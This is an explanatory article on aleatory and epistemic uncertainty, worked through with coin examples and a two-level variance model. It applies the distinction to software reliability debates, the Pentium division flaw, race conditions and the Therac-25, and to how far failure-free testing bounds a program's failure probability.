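# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in software and in trained neural networks

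## The two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast of how a system will behave can be uncertain for two reasons. The process that produces the behaviour may involve randomness, or the forecaster may not know enough about the system. Engineers and statisticians call the first aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Both arise with ordinary software and with neural networks.

One of two coins is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails. A friend drew it from a bag that held one of each, and nobody has looked at it. The forecast for the first toss is 50% heads for both coins. Suppose both land heads. The second coin must then have two heads, so every later toss of it will also land heads. Nobody has learned anything about the fair coin, so the forecast for its next toss is still 50% heads.

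Both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads on a single toss, but the forecasts for a series of tosses differ even before the first one. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 in 2 with the other, which always lands the same way. In 1,000 tosses, the fair coin has about a 95% chance of landing heads between 469 and 531 times, while the other will land heads either 1,000 times or never.

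### Definitions

Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in a process, and it remains even after a full description of the process at the chosen level of detail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of a system, and the right information would remove it. The names come from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. Machine-learning papers mostly use "aleatoric" instead of "aleatory".

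The uncertainty about the fair coin is purely aleatory. The same is true of the die that the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers describes in *Aleatory Uncertainty and the River Rubicon*. Someone who knows that the die is fair has no epistemic uncertainty left but still cannot predict the next roll. The uncertainty about the second coin is entirely epistemic, at least once the friend has drawn it.

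Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a coin with an unknown chance of heads. An observer can estimate that chance more accurately by watching more tosses, although halving the error takes four times as many. The next toss stays uncertain however many the observer watches. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mix in wind loads on a building. The wind varies from year to year, and the engineer has only a limited record for estimating how much it varies. The paper attributes the first uncertainty to the structure and its surroundings, and the second to the observer.

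The right information would remove epistemic uncertainty, but that information may be impossible to get. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) says that more thought or more experiment can reduce epistemic uncertainty without necessarily bringing it to zero.

### Where the distinction comes from

The word "probability" has long had both meanings. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced their history in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975; second edition 2006), whose chapter *Duality* places the birth of probability in the decade around 1660. Some of the early work concerned how often things happen. Christiaan Huygens wrote the first published textbook on probability, which dealt with dice games, in 1657, and John Graunt drew the first extensive statistical conclusions from London's death records in 1662. In the same years, Blaise Pascal applied the reasoning to belief in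 God and the young Leibniz thought of applying it to legal problems, both of which concern how strongly the evidence supports a belief.

In the summary that the historian Lorraine Daston gives in *The History of Emergences* (2007), Hacking explains the mixture by arguing that an older notion of probability, opinion backed by authority, fused in the seventeenth century with the idea that things themselves can serve as evidence. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell challenged his dating after finding much the same concept of evidence in ancient works on rhetoric and divination, and Hacking later acknowledged the force of their case. Few people dispute that probability has two meanings. In Daston's example, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain may mean how sure the meteorologists are, or how often it rained on similar days in the past. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed separate labels, probability₁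 and probability₂, but they never caught on. The standard axioms of probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933, fit both meanings, so the mathematics does not force a choice between them.

*Two faces of probability*, from Understanding Uncertainty, illustrates the disagreement with an example that Laplace discussed in the early nineteenth century. Someone knows that a coin is biased but not which way. If probability measures belief, the chance of heads is ½, since there is no reason to favour either side. If probability is instead a property of the coin, the chance of heads is unknown but cannot be ½. The two-headed or two-tailed coin is Laplace's coin with the largest possible bias.

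Engineers had a practical reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In earthquake engineering, a US expert group called the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee made treating them separately a fundamental part of its method, according to the review of its report in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. An analyst who follows the method produces a family of hazard curves. Each curve accounts for the randomness of earthquakes, and the spread between the curves represents what seismologists do not know.

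Nuclear risk analysts did something similar. Their models typically include the probability p that a component, such as a valve, fails when needed. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) interprets p as the fraction that would fail in a large population of equivalent components under equivalent demands, which makes p an aleatory probability. An analyst who has only a short service record for the component does not know p exactly, and that ignorance is epistemic. The paper describes the NUREG-1150 reactor studies as perhaps the most recent set, as of 2012, to model both kinds of uncertainty systematically and at length.

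### The two-level model

The nuclear analysts' p leads to a simple model with two levels. The outer level is an unknown success probability p, with a probability distribution that expresses what the forecaster believes about it. The inner level is a series of n trials that are independent given p, each succeeding with probability p. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) contains a small version with two coins, each with a fixed probability of landing heads, where nobody knows which coin is in use.

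The quantity of interest is the average of the n trials, that is, the fraction that succeed. Its variance, the usual measure of how far it may stray from its expected value, is

Var(average) = E[p(1−p)]/n + Var(p)

where E means the expected value over the forecaster's distribution for p. The two terms come from the two levels. For a known p, one trial has variance p(1−p), and the average of n independent trials has variance p(1−p)/n. The expected value of that over the possible values of p is the first term, the aleatory part. For a known p, too, the average has expected value p. Since p is in fact unknown, this expected value is itself uncertain, with variance Var(p), and that is the second term, the epistemic part.

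With the fair coin, p is certain to be ½, so the first term is ¼ divided by n and the second is zero. With the second coin, p is either 0 or 1. In both cases p(1−p) is zero, so the first term is zero and the second is ¼. The table adds a mixed case, a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 40% or 60%.

| Coin | E[p(1−p)] | Var(p) | Variance, n = 1 | Variance, n = 100 | Variance, n = 10,000 |
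|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% or 60% heads | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0124 | 0.010024 |

Repetition shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. For the mixed coin, going from 100 tosses to 10,000 barely reduces the variance, because it cannot fall below 0.01.

All three coins have the same variance at n = 1 because, with a single trial, the two terms always add up to m(1−m), where m is the expected value of p. This total depends only on m, not on the mix of the two kinds of uncertainty. So the probability of a single event cannot show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) acknowledge that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that only has to make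 a prediction.

Repeating the toss leaves Var(p) unchanged in the formula because the formula describes a forecast made before seeing any result. Planning more tosses does not change what the observer believes about p, but seeing a result does. One toss of the second coin reveals p exactly, so Var(p) falls to zero. The mixed coin takes more tosses to identify. One head raises the probability of the 60% version only from 0.5 to 0.6, but 60 heads in 100 tosses would put the odds in its favour at about 3,300 to 1.

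Var(p) is also the covariance between any two trials, a measure of how far they tend to come out alike, and this meaning matters more in practice. The trials are independent given p, but a forecaster who does not know p has to treat them as dependent, because a success on one is evidence that p is high and so makes success on the next more likely. The structural engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that epistemic uncertainty can introduce this kind of dependence, and that an analyst who models the uncertainty wrongly may miss it. The resulting error can be large. Raising ½ to the tenth power gives the correct chance of ten heads for the fair coin, but a chance 512 times too low for the other coin.

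Reliability engineers use the same two levels for failures. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, both normally distributed. The structure fails if the load exceeds its strength, which has a probability of about 0.27%. This calculation assumes the four numbers are known. If the mean load were really 25, the probability would be about 1%. Uncertainty about the mean load therefore produces a range of failure probabilities at the outer level, while the inner level covers the random variation in load and strength.

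The outer-level probability of ½ for "two-headed" came from a bag with one coin of each sort, but most engineering problems have nothing like the bag to supply a distribution. Some engineers would rather give only upper and lower bounds than invent one. For the second coin, they would say that the chance of heads lies somewhere between 0 and 1, which is accurate but not very useful. Li and colleagues recommend choosing between bounds and a distribution according to the information available. Bounds suit scarce data, but there is no built-in way to update them with new observations. A distribution for p can be updated, but its starting point is subjective.

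Variance is only one way to measure epistemic uncertainty, and machine-learning researchers disagree about which measure to use. The ICLR Blogposts article *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* shows that if p is known to be either 0 or 1, but not which, epistemic uncertainty is maximal under one definition and close to zero under another.

### Who decides which kind it is

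The fair coin, used so far as an example of pure chance, obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who could measure its speed and spin as it left the thumb might predict how it lands. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this case to argue that the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" are unambiguous only within a particular model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the coin's randomness irreducible for everyone except Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle.

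Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The label therefore depends on the model and on what the modeller can do, so uncertainty about the same toss may change from aleatory to epistemic when the modeller gets a fast camera. That is why the definition of aleatory uncertainty above includes the words "at the chosen level of detail".

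To see what changing the label does in the two-level model, suppose that the camera and a computer can predict each toss of the fair coin correctly 90% of the time. Given the measurements, the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. For a single toss, the first term (aleatory) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the second (epistemic) rises from 0 to 0.16, so the total is still 0.25 but most of it is now epistemic. The fraction of heads in 1,000 tosses is exactly as predictable as before, because each toss has its own speed and spin and these unknowns average out. The second coin's unknown does not average out, because every toss shares it. Epistemic uncertainty therefore remains over many tosses only if the tosses have the unknown in common.

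An analyst modeling earthquakes in a region can treat them as random events, or can model faults whose number, position and state of stress are uncertain. The National Academies panel noted that the total uncertainty and the average hazard are about the same either way, but the epistemic share is much greater in the model with faults. *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction* (Douglas, 2017) illustrates the same shift toward epistemic uncertainty as methods for predicting ground motion grow more sophisticated.

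The panel therefore distrusted decisions based on the spread between hazard curves, because the epistemic share, and so the decision, would depend on which of several legitimate models an analyst picked. It gave the example of a coin flip. Uncertainty about the result is aleatory before the flip and epistemic once the coin has landed but is still hidden, yet a rational person would bet the same way both times. The panel allowed an exception for cases where new findings may raise the estimated hazard during a building's life. How much people may yet learn matters then, because the owner may face an expensive retrofit and it makes sense to plan for that now.

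Unwin and colleagues tested how much it matters which inputs are labelled epistemic and which aleatory. They took a physical model of a reactor weld that cracks under stress and calculated the pressure at which it would rupture, drawing the epistemic inputs at random in an outer loop and the aleatory inputs in an inner one. Then they moved inputs from one loop to the other. They concluded that if the analyst reports the two kinds of uncertainty separately, findings meant to guide decisions are generally unlikely to stay the same when inputs are relabelled. Pooling all the results gives the same answer whatever the labels, but it discards the distinction between the two kinds.

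The second coin shows that when the two uncertainties are reported separately, the result depends on what the analyst counts as random. An analyst who counts the draw from the bag as random will report an average of 50% heads, with no epistemic uncertainty about it. An analyst who treats the coin as already drawn will report an average of either 0% or 100%, with epistemic uncertainty about which. Both would give the same odds on any sequence of tosses, provided the first remembers that every toss uses the same coin.

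Some theorists go further and hold that there is only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge. The seismic committee cited Bruno de Finetti for this view. Li and colleagues disagree, arguing that the two kinds have different sources and that blending them can bias an analysis. The panel's case seems right for a decision that depends on one average hazard figure, where the mix of the two kinds doesn't matter, much as it doesn't for a single toss. It is weaker when many trials share an unknown, because a forecaster who ignores Var(p) will then get the odds wrong. The labels may be a matter of convenience, but a forecast still has to account for which trials share an unknown.

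### Programs, networks and training

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. People usually write the instructions, or have software write them, and a mistake stays in the program until someone corrects it.

A neural network is also a calculation on a computer. The computer turns the input, such as a picture or a sentence, into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to produce an output. The numbers it multiplies by are the network's weights. A large network has billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand. The weights determine what the network does with an input, much as instructions do in an ordinary program.

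Training is the procedure that finds the weights. The computer usually starts from random values. It then runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many times. One execution of the whole procedure is called a training run and produces one fixed set of weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word from the ones before it.

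A neural network's starting weights are random, and usually so is the order of its training examples, so two training runs on the same data can produce different networks. Researchers disagree about whether that variation is aleatory or epistemic.

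## How a deterministic program comes to fail unpredictably

A program is deterministic if the same inputs, from the same starting state, always lead to the same result. Many ordinary programs are close to deterministic, yet their users cannot tell when the next failure will occur. The unpredictability comes partly from not knowing the program and partly from the way people use it.

### From mistake to failure

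Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more. The programmer writes "more than 50" by mistake, so the program charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The wrong comparison is a fault, a defect that is in the program whether or not it has ever caused trouble. A failure is an event in which the program does the wrong thing on a particular input, as it does when a customer spends exactly £50. Every order of exactly £50 will fail in the same way, and no other order will.

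Metal parts wear out and break, but a program has no physical source of failure. The reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996), therefore attributes all software unreliability to design faults, which come from human errors of thought. These errors can occur before any programming begins. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the software did what its requirements specified. The requirements called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failed.

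How often a fault causes failures depends on the inputs. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. If F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, and q(i) is the probability that the next input is i, then

p = sum of q(i) over all inputs i in F

is the failure probability per demand, the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its pattern of use. If one order in 200 comes to exactly £50, p is 0.5%. A second shop might run the same program but sell mostly £25 gift vouchers, usually in pairs. If half its orders come to £50, p is 50%. The fault is identical in both shops, but the second sees 100 times as many failures per order.

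Uncertainty enters this chain in two places. The first is F, the set of inputs that cause failure. The programmer has either made the mistake or not, and the program's text already determines which inputs will fail, so uncertainty about F is epistemic. The second is the arrival of inputs. Nobody controls what customers will order next, and an engineer can model their orders as random draws from the profile, so this uncertainty is aleatory. The last step adds no uncertainty, because an input in F always produces a failure. Littlewood names the same two sources, ignorance of which inputs will cause failure and the inability to say which inputs will arrive.

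In the two-level model, p is now the probability of failure. Ignorance of F and of the profile belongs to the outer level, and the draw of inputs belongs to the inner level. A shop that knows everything about its fault and its customers still cannot predict which order will fail next. For a payroll program that processes the same 500 unchanging salaries every month, almost all the uncertainty is at the outer level. Its inputs do not vary, so it will either make the same errors every month or never make any, like the coin with two heads or two tails.

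### Determinism and predictability

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, argue that probability can apply to deterministic software because a deterministic program is not necessarily predictable. They say that people who deny this confuse the two properties. They call a program "nominally deterministic" if its language definition gives every step an exact effect. For example, the instruction "add 1 to x" turns a stored 4 into a 5 and leaves every other stored value alone. The starting contents of memory and the sequence of inputs therefore allow only one path through such a program.

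Real programs do not always meet this standard. The official definition of C, a widely used programming language, leaves the effect of some statements to the compiler, the software that translates the program into instructions for the machine. The same program may therefore behave differently when translated by different compilers. Programmers of critical systems often avoid such statements. Even then, heat or humidity may cause intermittent faults in the processor.

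But a program that meets the standard perfectly can still be unpredictable, and Ladkin and colleagues give two examples. The first is a pseudo-random number generator, which uses a fixed rule to produce numbers that look random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. The same starting number, called the random seed, always gives the same sequence. Anyone could work out this toy's rule, and its output repeats after 16 numbers. For the best generators, predicting the output without running the generator would take more computing than anyone has available. These generators are useful because programmers can treat the numbers as random and still repeat a test exactly. The random choices in training a neural network usually come from such generators.

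The second example is a short calculation repeated many times. The program starts with x = 0.534 and keeps replacing x with λ(1−x²)−1, where λ is a fixed number. At the end it sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, the first few values of x are about 0.430, 0.631 and 0.204. The sequence is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting value grow until they dominate the result. The gap between two nearby sequences doubles at each step on average, so a difference in the tenth decimal place dominates within about 35 steps.

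Computers keep only about 16 significant digits of such numbers, and the rounding errors grow in the same way. After some 50 or 60 steps, the computed x may be far from the mathematically correct one. The only way to find the computed y for a particular start is to run the program. Over many starting values, though, x ends below 0.5 about two-thirds of the time. A forecaster who has not run the program can reasonably give y = 1 a probability of two-thirds, although nothing in the program is random.

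Ladkin and colleagues compare this with guessing the number of orange Smarties in a jar. The number is fixed, but the players do not know it and can sensibly bet on it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey based a theory of probability on such bets in 1926. The uncertainty in both programs is also epistemic, because knowing the seed would remove it in one and a long calculation would remove it in the other. An engineer who does not intend to look up the seed may still model the generator's output as random.

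### The dispute over failure rates

Hardware engineers routinely quote failure rates for their components, and some want one for software too, but standards bodies disagree about whether they should have it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing of software. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

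Littlewood defended the use of failure rates for software in a March 2015 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Jensen, 2015) quotes the message in full. Littlewood granted that software fails systematically, meaning that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when those circumstances are exactly repeated. But nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. He concluded that execution is a random process, and he called the uncertainty about when it will fail aleatory. On this view, measures such as the probability of failure per demand make as much sense for software as for hardware.

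The consultant Nick Tudor (2015) disagreed the next day in the same discussion, arguing that a program either works in its context of use or does not. In his view, failures that seem random show only that the world is messy, not that the program's execution is random. He thought that including software reliability in standards cost industry and taxpayers money, and he wanted it removed.

Littlewood and Tudor agree about what happens when a known program meets a known input. Tudor's objection is fair if someone treats a failure rate as a property of the program alone, since the two shops run the same program and have quite different rates. It has less force against a rate for a program together with an operational profile, which is what a user needs to know.

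Douglas Jensen, who had worked on military systems for decades, accepted that the failures are uncertain but doubted that probability is the right way to describe them. He wrote that failures in combat are irregular and depend on one another, partly because an opponent is trying to cause them. An enemy who learns which inputs make a program fail will supply those inputs, and a profile based on peacetime use will then be little help in predicting how often it fails.

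Many reliability models treat the runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, the inner level of the two-level model, with independent trials and a constant probability of success. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue that the probability is usually not constant. They describe a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can hold numbers up to 65,535, so the program succeeds 65,535 times in a row. On the next run the counter returns to zero and the program gives a wrong answer. Another of their example programs cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

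Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that these examples break the model's rules. An engineer must first define a trial by its starting state, input and outcome. If the system resets its memory before each trial, the counter always starts at zero and earlier runs do not affect later ones. If it does not, the trials are not independent and the engineer should not use the model. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and future dates lie outside the observed range. Ladkin sees no basis for confidence about them, however long the program has run.

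The leap-year case also fits poorly with the idea that inputs arrive by chance, because the calendar is predictable. Anyone who knew about the fault could name the day of the failure years ahead, but four years of success would give no warning of it. All the uncertainty about that failure is epistemic, so a model that treats the dates as random draws wrongly classifies it as aleatory.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, argue that the model fits systems that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Such a system may go a year between demands, so the result of one demand is unlikely to affect the next, and there are good reasons to expect p to stay roughly constant for some time. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and engineers eventually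 showed by statistical testing that it met this target. Littlewood and Strigini add that researchers have long had more general models for programs that carry memory from one run to the next.

Daniels and Tudor allow that a constant probability may be reasonable for a simple safety interlock with no memory, and Ladkin agrees that it is wrong for a program with a leftover counter. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many real systems meet the conditions. This can be hard to establish, because a program may depend on inputs that its makers do not know about. Ladkin retells an experiment in which a team jammed GPS signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area, where its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told the team that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS for timing. The owner could not have learned how the radar behaved without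 GPS from years of good service with it.

The two sides also agree that nobody can demonstrate in advance that a system meets the most extreme targets, such as the one failure in a billion hours that regulators ask of some aircraft systems. Daniels and Tudor would rely instead on careful development and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification. In support they cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to do what its requirements specified. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a statistical argument, but made without statistical analysis. They call the record impressive, but say it came from years of flying and does not show, before the next aircraft type enters service, that it will be as safe.

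Refusing to use a record of past performance also has drawbacks. Ladkin describes a company whose sensors have gone decades without a software failure. Because the company designed them before IEC 61508 existed, the standard nominally requires it to rewrite the software for any new safety-critical use. The rewritten version might contain new faults and would have no service history to support it. Ladkin's argument is persuasive where the new use resembles the old one, but otherwise the old record may not apply.

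### The Pentium division flaw

A flaw in Intel's Pentium processor shows how much a failure rate can depend on assumptions about use. The flaw was a mistake in the chip's design, not a broken part. Daniels and Tudor note that complex electronics can fail in much the same way as software. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found the flaw while working with the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) recounts that his Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly.

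The Pentium looked up part of each division in a built-in table. Intel said that five entries were missing because of an error in a script. The Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* reports that the chip used a zero where the table should have contained a two. Most divisions never reached a missing entry. According to *The Pentium Problem*, critics pointed out in 1994 that the divisions that produced an error did so every time.

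Intel estimated the risk in a white paper, Sharangpani and Barton (1994), *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. Intel assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely in both numbers of a division, which meant that one division in 9 billion would go wrong. It also assumed that an average spreadsheet user did 1,000 divisions a day. These rounded figures give one error in nearly 25,000 years, and Intel published a figure of 27,000 years.

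IBM Research (1994) reached a very different estimate of one error every 24 days, and IBM stopped selling computers with the chip. Its researchers had found that errors occur only when the divisor is "bad", meaning that it has a long run of 1s in binary. Such runs are rare in random digits but much more common in the results of everyday arithmetic. For example, a computer cannot store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so when it subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, it gets a number slightly below 3. That number ends in a long run of 1s in binary, much as a decimal number slightly below 3 might be 2.99999.

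The researchers added, subtracted, multiplied and divided simple decimal numbers and counted how often the result was a bad divisor. The rate ranged from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250, and they settled on 1 in 1,000. They estimated that dividing by a bad divisor would trigger the error 1 time in 100,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one error in 100 million divisions.

IBM also assumed far more divisions. A spreadsheet does nearly 5,000 a second while it recalculates, so 15 minutes of recalculation a day adds up to 4.2 million. At that rate, 100 million divisions take about 24 days.

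The two companies disagreed about both the chance of an error in each division and the number of divisions. Comparing the results from all four combinations of their figures shows how much each disagreement mattered.

| Chance of error per division | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | 9 million days, or about 25,000 years | About 2,100 days, or 6 years |
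| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | 100,000 days, or about 270 years | 24 days |

IBM's odds alone shorten the time between errors by a factor of 90, and its workload by a factor of 4,200. Most of the gap therefore came from how many divisions people do, although much of the argument was about which numbers they divide. Even with Intel's odds, a user with IBM's workload could expect an error about every six years.

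Both companies could have been right about the chip, because their figures also depended on assumptions about how people use it. Intel treated all patterns as equally likely, which does not describe a spreadsheet full of prices. IBM's workload is also open to question, because a spreadsheet that recalculates for 15 minutes repeats many of the same divisions, and the chip gives the same answer each time. One user might get the same error thousands of times in a day while many others get none for months. The average over all users could still be right, but "every 24 days" would be a poor forecast for any one of them. IBM Research acknowledged that a particular user could see many more errors than its estimate or none at all.

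Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* describes an independent study by Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist there. He found error rates from one in 40 billion divisions, with perfectly random numbers, to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. Edelman (1997), in a mathematical analysis of the flaw, doubted that anyone could work out the risk to Pentium users as a whole. By then, engineers knew the fault in detail but still lacked the operational profile, and their uncertainty about it was also epistemic.

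When an error occurred, its size varied. IBM's researchers made up a 22.5-month contract and calculated the yearly pay after tax. The Pentium gave $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67. Few people would notice the 14-cent difference, let alone trace it to the processor. Intel eventually agreed to replace all the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

### Faults that depend on timing

The Pentium gave the same wrong answer whenever it divided the same two numbers. But some programs fail once and then work when the user enters the same data again. The cause is often a race condition, in which two parts of a system run at the same time and the result depends on which one acts first.

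Suppose a couple has £100 in a joint account, and each of them takes out £30 from a different cash machine. Normally the first machine reads a balance of £100 and writes back £70, then the second reads £70 and writes back £40. But if the second machine reads the balance before the first has written its result, both start from £100 and both write £70. The bank has paid out £60 and recorded only £30. The requests are the same in both cases, and only their timing differs, perhaps by a few thousandths of a second.

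In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray called faults of this kind Heisenbugs, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, whose name people associate with the idea that observing something disturbs it. Running a program under a debugging tool slows it down, which changes the timing and may make the failure disappear. Gray contrasted Heisenbugs with Bohrbugs, which cause a failure every time and are named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom. Restarting a program will often get it past a Heisenbug, but a Bohrbug will stop it again at the same place.

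Littlewood's remark that software that has failed once will always fail again when the circumstances are exactly repeated also holds for a Heisenbug, because the circumstances include the timing. An engineer who could record every event to the microsecond could count the timing as part of the input, and the program would be deterministic again. Hardly anyone has such a record, so engineers usually treat the timing as random. The failing set then no longer separates inputs that always work from inputs that always fail. Some inputs fail on a small fraction of attempts, so a test that passes once may fail on the next try.

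Ladkin and colleagues list the absence of race conditions among the things a program needs to be deterministic in practice. They illustrate the danger with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s, some of them fatal. In one version of the fault, the operator entered the wrong type of treatment and then corrected it on the screen. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the software missed the change. The screen showed the right treatment while the machine was set up for a dangerous mixture of the two. Slow typists never saw the problem, but operators became faster with practice. The manufacturer could not reproduce the failure at first. A hospital physicist and the operator reproduced it by entering the data repeatedly until they found that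 it depended on her typing speed.

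## What testing reveals about an undiscovered defect

A tester runs a program on 1,000 inputs, and it handles all of them correctly. The program may still contain a fault, and the tests have not changed its failure probability per demand, p. They have changed the tester's knowledge of p by making large values implausible, since a program that fails often would probably have failed during the tests.

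### How far a run of successes narrows p

If the inputs are independent draws from the operational profile, a program with failure probability p passes n tests in a row with probability (1−p)^n. A program that fails on 1% of demands would pass all of 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that fails on 0.1% would pass them all 37% of the time. Passing 1,000 tests is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

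A common upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1−p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on p, the probability that the program fails a test, is 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.03% takes 10,000 tests without a failure. The 0.3% bound means that a program with a higher p would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of 1,000 tests. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%.

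To put a probability on p itself, the tester has to start with a probability distribution for p before the tests, called a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior at each value of p by the chance that such a program would have produced the observed results, and rescales the total to 1. After n clean tests the new distribution, called the posterior, has density

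(n+1)(1−p)^n

The posterior probability that p exceeds some value b is (1−b)^(n+1). This is the earlier formula with one extra test, so the 95% bound is again about 3/n, but the tester can now read the 95% as the probability that p is below the bound.

Higher confidence requires more tests. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) calculate that 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to miles driven. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, that self-driving cars would need 275 million test miles for 95% confidence in a death rate of about 1 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

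### The next 1,000 demands

With a uniform prior, the expected value of p after n clean tests is 1/(n+2). After 1,000 tests it is 1/1,002, and this is also the chance that the next demand fails. The chance that the next m demands all pass is the average of (1−p)^m over the posterior, which works out as

(n+1)/(n+m+1)

The probability of no failure in another 1,000 demands is 1,001/2,001, or about 50%. A forecaster who knew that the failure probability per demand, p, was exactly 1/1,002 would calculate (1−1/1,002)^1,000, which is about 37%. The two forecasters give the same probability of failure on the next demand, but their forecasts for the next 1,000 differ by about 13 percentage points.

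The gap arises because the demands share the same unknown p. The next demand passes with probability 1,001/1,002. If it does, the tester has 1,001 clean results, and the probability of passing the following demand rises to 1,002/1,003. The probability keeps rising with each pass, reaching 2,000/2,001 for the last demand. Multiplied together, the thousand fractions cancel to 1,001/2,001. The forecaster who knows p learns nothing from a success, and so raises 1,001/1,002 to the thousandth power.

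A simpler case shows the same effect without any updating. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 2/1,002, so that its average is again 1/1,002. The program is certain to survive 1,000 demands if p is 0 and has about a 14% chance if p is 2/1,002, so its overall chance of survival is about 57%. A value of p below the average raises the chance of survival by more than a value equally far above the average reduces it.

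Both forecasters expect about one failure in the next 1,000 demands if nobody repairs the program in the meantime. But the failures are more likely to come in groups when p is unknown. If at least one occurs, the expected total is then 2.0, compared with 1.6 when p is exactly 1/1,002.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, proved that the gap always has the same direction. If the expected value of p is q, then whatever the distribution of p,

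(1−q)^t ≤ chance of surviving t demands ≤ 1−q

The lower limit applies when p is certain to equal q. The upper limit applies when the program either fails on every demand, with probability q, or never fails, like the coin with two heads or two tails.

Safety analysts often put an average failure probability into their calculations as if it were the true value. The result shows that this is cautious, but the error can be large enough to reverse a choice between two systems. In Strigini and Wright's example, one system has a failure probability per demand of almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and it survives 1,000 demands with probability 0.905. Another has an average failure probability of 1 in 100, but nearly all of that average comes from a small chance that it hardly works at all, and it survives with probability close to 0.99. The second system is therefore almost ten times less likely to fail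 over those demands, even though its average failure probability is 100 times higher.

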